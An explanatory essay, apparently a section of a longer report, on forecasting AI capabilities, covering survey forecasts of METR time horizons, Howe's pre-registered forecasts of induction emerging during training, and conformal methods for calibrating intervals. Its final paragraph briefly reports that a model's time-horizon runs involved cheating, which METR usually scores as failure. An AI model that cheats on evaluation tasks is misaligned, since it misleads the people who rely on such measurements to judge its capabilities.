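People can allow for changes that a fitted line ignores, such as a new training method. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on earlier questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was how long METR's longest 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, would be by the end of the year.

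| Group | Median forecast, 80% horizon at end of 2026 | Median year for an 80% horizon of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Most of the increase that the experts expected by December had happened within three weeks. Their median forecast implies that the horizon doubles about every 216 days, which is close to METR's long-run trend and much slower than the recent one.

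The two expert medians are also hard to reconcile. At 216 days per doubling, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach 8 hours by autumn 2027, not 2030. Some experts may have expected a slowdown, and the median answers to different questions need not come from the same person.

The institute's summary gives medians for these questions, and the spread between the three groups is not an uncertainty interval. If the medians prove too low, that single miss won't show whether individual experts' intervals were too narrow unless those intervals were also recorded. The experts did give a range for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defines by performance across all mainly non-physical occupations, but decades may pass before anyone can score that forecast. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

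A single expert's interval also leaves out the disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for about half the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. If the forecasts follow bell curves, an 80% interval as wide as a typical expert's own, centred on the panel's combined distribution, contains only about 64% of that distribution, so planners who consult one or two experts should widen the ranges they get.

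Earlier forecasts of AI progress have been too slow in some cases and too fast in others. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a tournament that began in 2022 underestimated AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated them more than other participants did. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a survey about 2025, scores on Cybench rose faster than the combined forecast, while some of the project's own forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. Moving every forecast a year or two earlier would have corrected some of these errors and worsened others.

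In January, a forecaster who now works at METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 (Planned Obsolescence, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, 2026). A month later, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the forecaster considered this much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could measure that. Traders had lowered their expectations in late 2025. On the market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, the chance of 16 hours or more fell from 30% in September to 15% in December.

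### Forecasts within a training run

Researchers who train small AI models can produce as many outcomes as they need. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when language models would develop induction during training. Induction lets a model continue a sequence that it has seen earlier in the same text. As a warning sign, Howe used a simpler component, already known to form first, that makes each token's position attend to the token before it.

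He trained 30 two-layer AI models that differed only in their random starting values. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training, and the warning came a median of 975 steps earlier. He also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, ten because their training text contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer. These 15 models show how often the warning is false.

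To build 90% intervals, he measured the time from warning to ability in 15 of the successful runs. The intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the outcome in all 15 of the others. He then fixed the rule publicly before training new AI models under different conditions:

| Blind test | Outcomes inside the interval |
|---|---|
| Wider AI model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
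| New learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 |

Across these tests, 24 of 25 outcomes fell inside the predicted intervals. Intervals with a true coverage of 80% would do that well only about 3% of the time. No capability trend offers comparable evidence. The last row adds less than the others because its interval was wide. The revised rule predicted that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning, and all five outcomes fell between 1.16 and 1.23.

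Howe revised the rule because the original failed outside the conditions of the first two blind tests. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the AI model, made the gap between warning and ability 2.3 times as long, so an interval centred on 975 steps would have missed the ability's emergence. The revised rule uses a ratio because the warning came about 84% of the way to emergence in all 80 usable runs.

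The original warning also gave false alarms. In a language Howe designed so that the warning component is useful even without induction, the warning went off in all ten runs where induction could not appear. The false alarms stopped when the warning also required an early change in the AI model's behaviour. With the warning suited to each language, Howe reports no false alarms in 33 runs where induction was blocked, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 9%.

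This is far from forecasting a dangerous ability in a frontier AI model. Howe worked alone with one consumer graphics card and registered his predictions in his own public repository instead of with an independent body. He tested a single ability with a known precursor, while most dangerous abilities have no known precursor. A frontier developer usually trains each large AI model once and has no blocked runs for comparison. Howe's forecasts also begin only after training is under way, and they predict a training step, not a calendar date years ahead. His procedure is still useful for forecasting capability trends because it fixes the rule, collects new outcomes, and includes cases where the predicted event cannot happen.

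### Widening intervals after past errors

If past intervals were too narrow, forecasters can widen the next ones. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) multiplies the distance from the median to each end of the interval by a factor. It chooses the factor separately for each forecast horizon so that intervals on past data reach the target coverage.

Suppose that five of ten 80% intervals contained the outcome. If true coverage is 50% and errors follow a bell curve, the intervals should be 1.9 times as wide. But five hits in ten are compatible with a true coverage anywhere from 19% to 81%, even if the forecasts are independent. Ten outcomes therefore can't determine how much to widen the intervals, since the right factor could be anywhere from 1, which means no change, to more than 5. Widening is still sensible when accounting for most known omissions,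 such as a possible change of trend, would make the interval wider.

Conformal prediction avoids the bell curve. The forecaster lists the sizes of $n$ past errors from smallest to largest and extends the new interval in each direction by the error in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. The chance that it is no larger than the chosen past error is then at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the shape of the distribution. An 80% interval needs at least 4 past errors, a 90% interval needs 9 and a 95% interval needs 19.

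The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of past errors. With nine past errors, the 90% interval is based on the largest one, so if that error happens to be small, the interval is too narrow. About one in twenty intervals built this way would contain the truth less than 72% of the time.

Exchangeability is plausible when a forecaster fills in missing results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hides some of the benchmark scores in its data, predicts them, and puts conformal 80% intervals around the predictions. The hidden and visible scores come from the same collection of AI models. Exchangeability is less plausible for future AI models, because they come from outside that collection and forecast errors tend to grow with distance from the data. The METR forecasts that started from 121 minutes were too low by 0.3, 0.3, 1.1 and at least 1.3 doublings, in order of release.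 A conformal forecaster who had the first three errors would have extended a 75% interval by 1.1 doublings, and the fourth outcome would have fallen outside it. Such intervals miss every time if each error is larger than the last.

Adaptive conformal methods drop the assumption of exchangeability and adjust after each outcome. If $\alpha_t$ is the error rate that the forecaster aims for at step $t$, the next one is

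$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a miss turns an 80% interval into an 84% one and a hit turns it into a 79% one. Over a long series, average coverage approaches the target even if the trend changes. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also estimates the average of recent errors, because a forecaster who is always too low should move the interval before widening it. That describes the METR comparison well. But a forecaster who predicts one year ahead waits a year for each correction, and needs dozens of corrections for the long-run average to mean much.

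A method with the right average coverage can still miss the outcomes that matter. *Phorecaster365* (2026), on pharmaceutical sales, distinguishes coverage across many forecasts from coverage for one product at one date. Similarly, a forecaster's intervals could contain 80% of outcomes across all AI models and benchmarks but miss most of the record-setting results in hacking, which are the ones safety teams mainly need to know about.

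### Counting the analyses tried

A good backtest is weaker evidence of calibration if the forecaster tried many methods and reported only the best. Suppose twelve methods all produce 80% intervals that actually contain the truth 50% of the time. Each method has a 5% chance of containing the truth in at least eight of ten forecasts, and so looking calibrated. If their results are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the twelve does that well. Methods applied to the same data give similar results, which lowers this figure, but reporting only the best method still overstates its coverage.

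Forecasters can reduce the problem by reporting every method they tried and testing the one they chose on AI models released afterwards. Howe lists his failed predictions beside his successful ones. One method, for a different kind of training run, had given a warning 34,200 steps ahead but raised false alarms on new runs. He reports that it had mostly been detecting his own changes to the training.

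One choice to settle in advance is how to score the outcome. Suppose the forecast range is 15 to 40 hours, like the one published in January. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon falls below that range if METR counts cheating as failure, as it usually does, but above it if METR discards those runs or counts them as successes.
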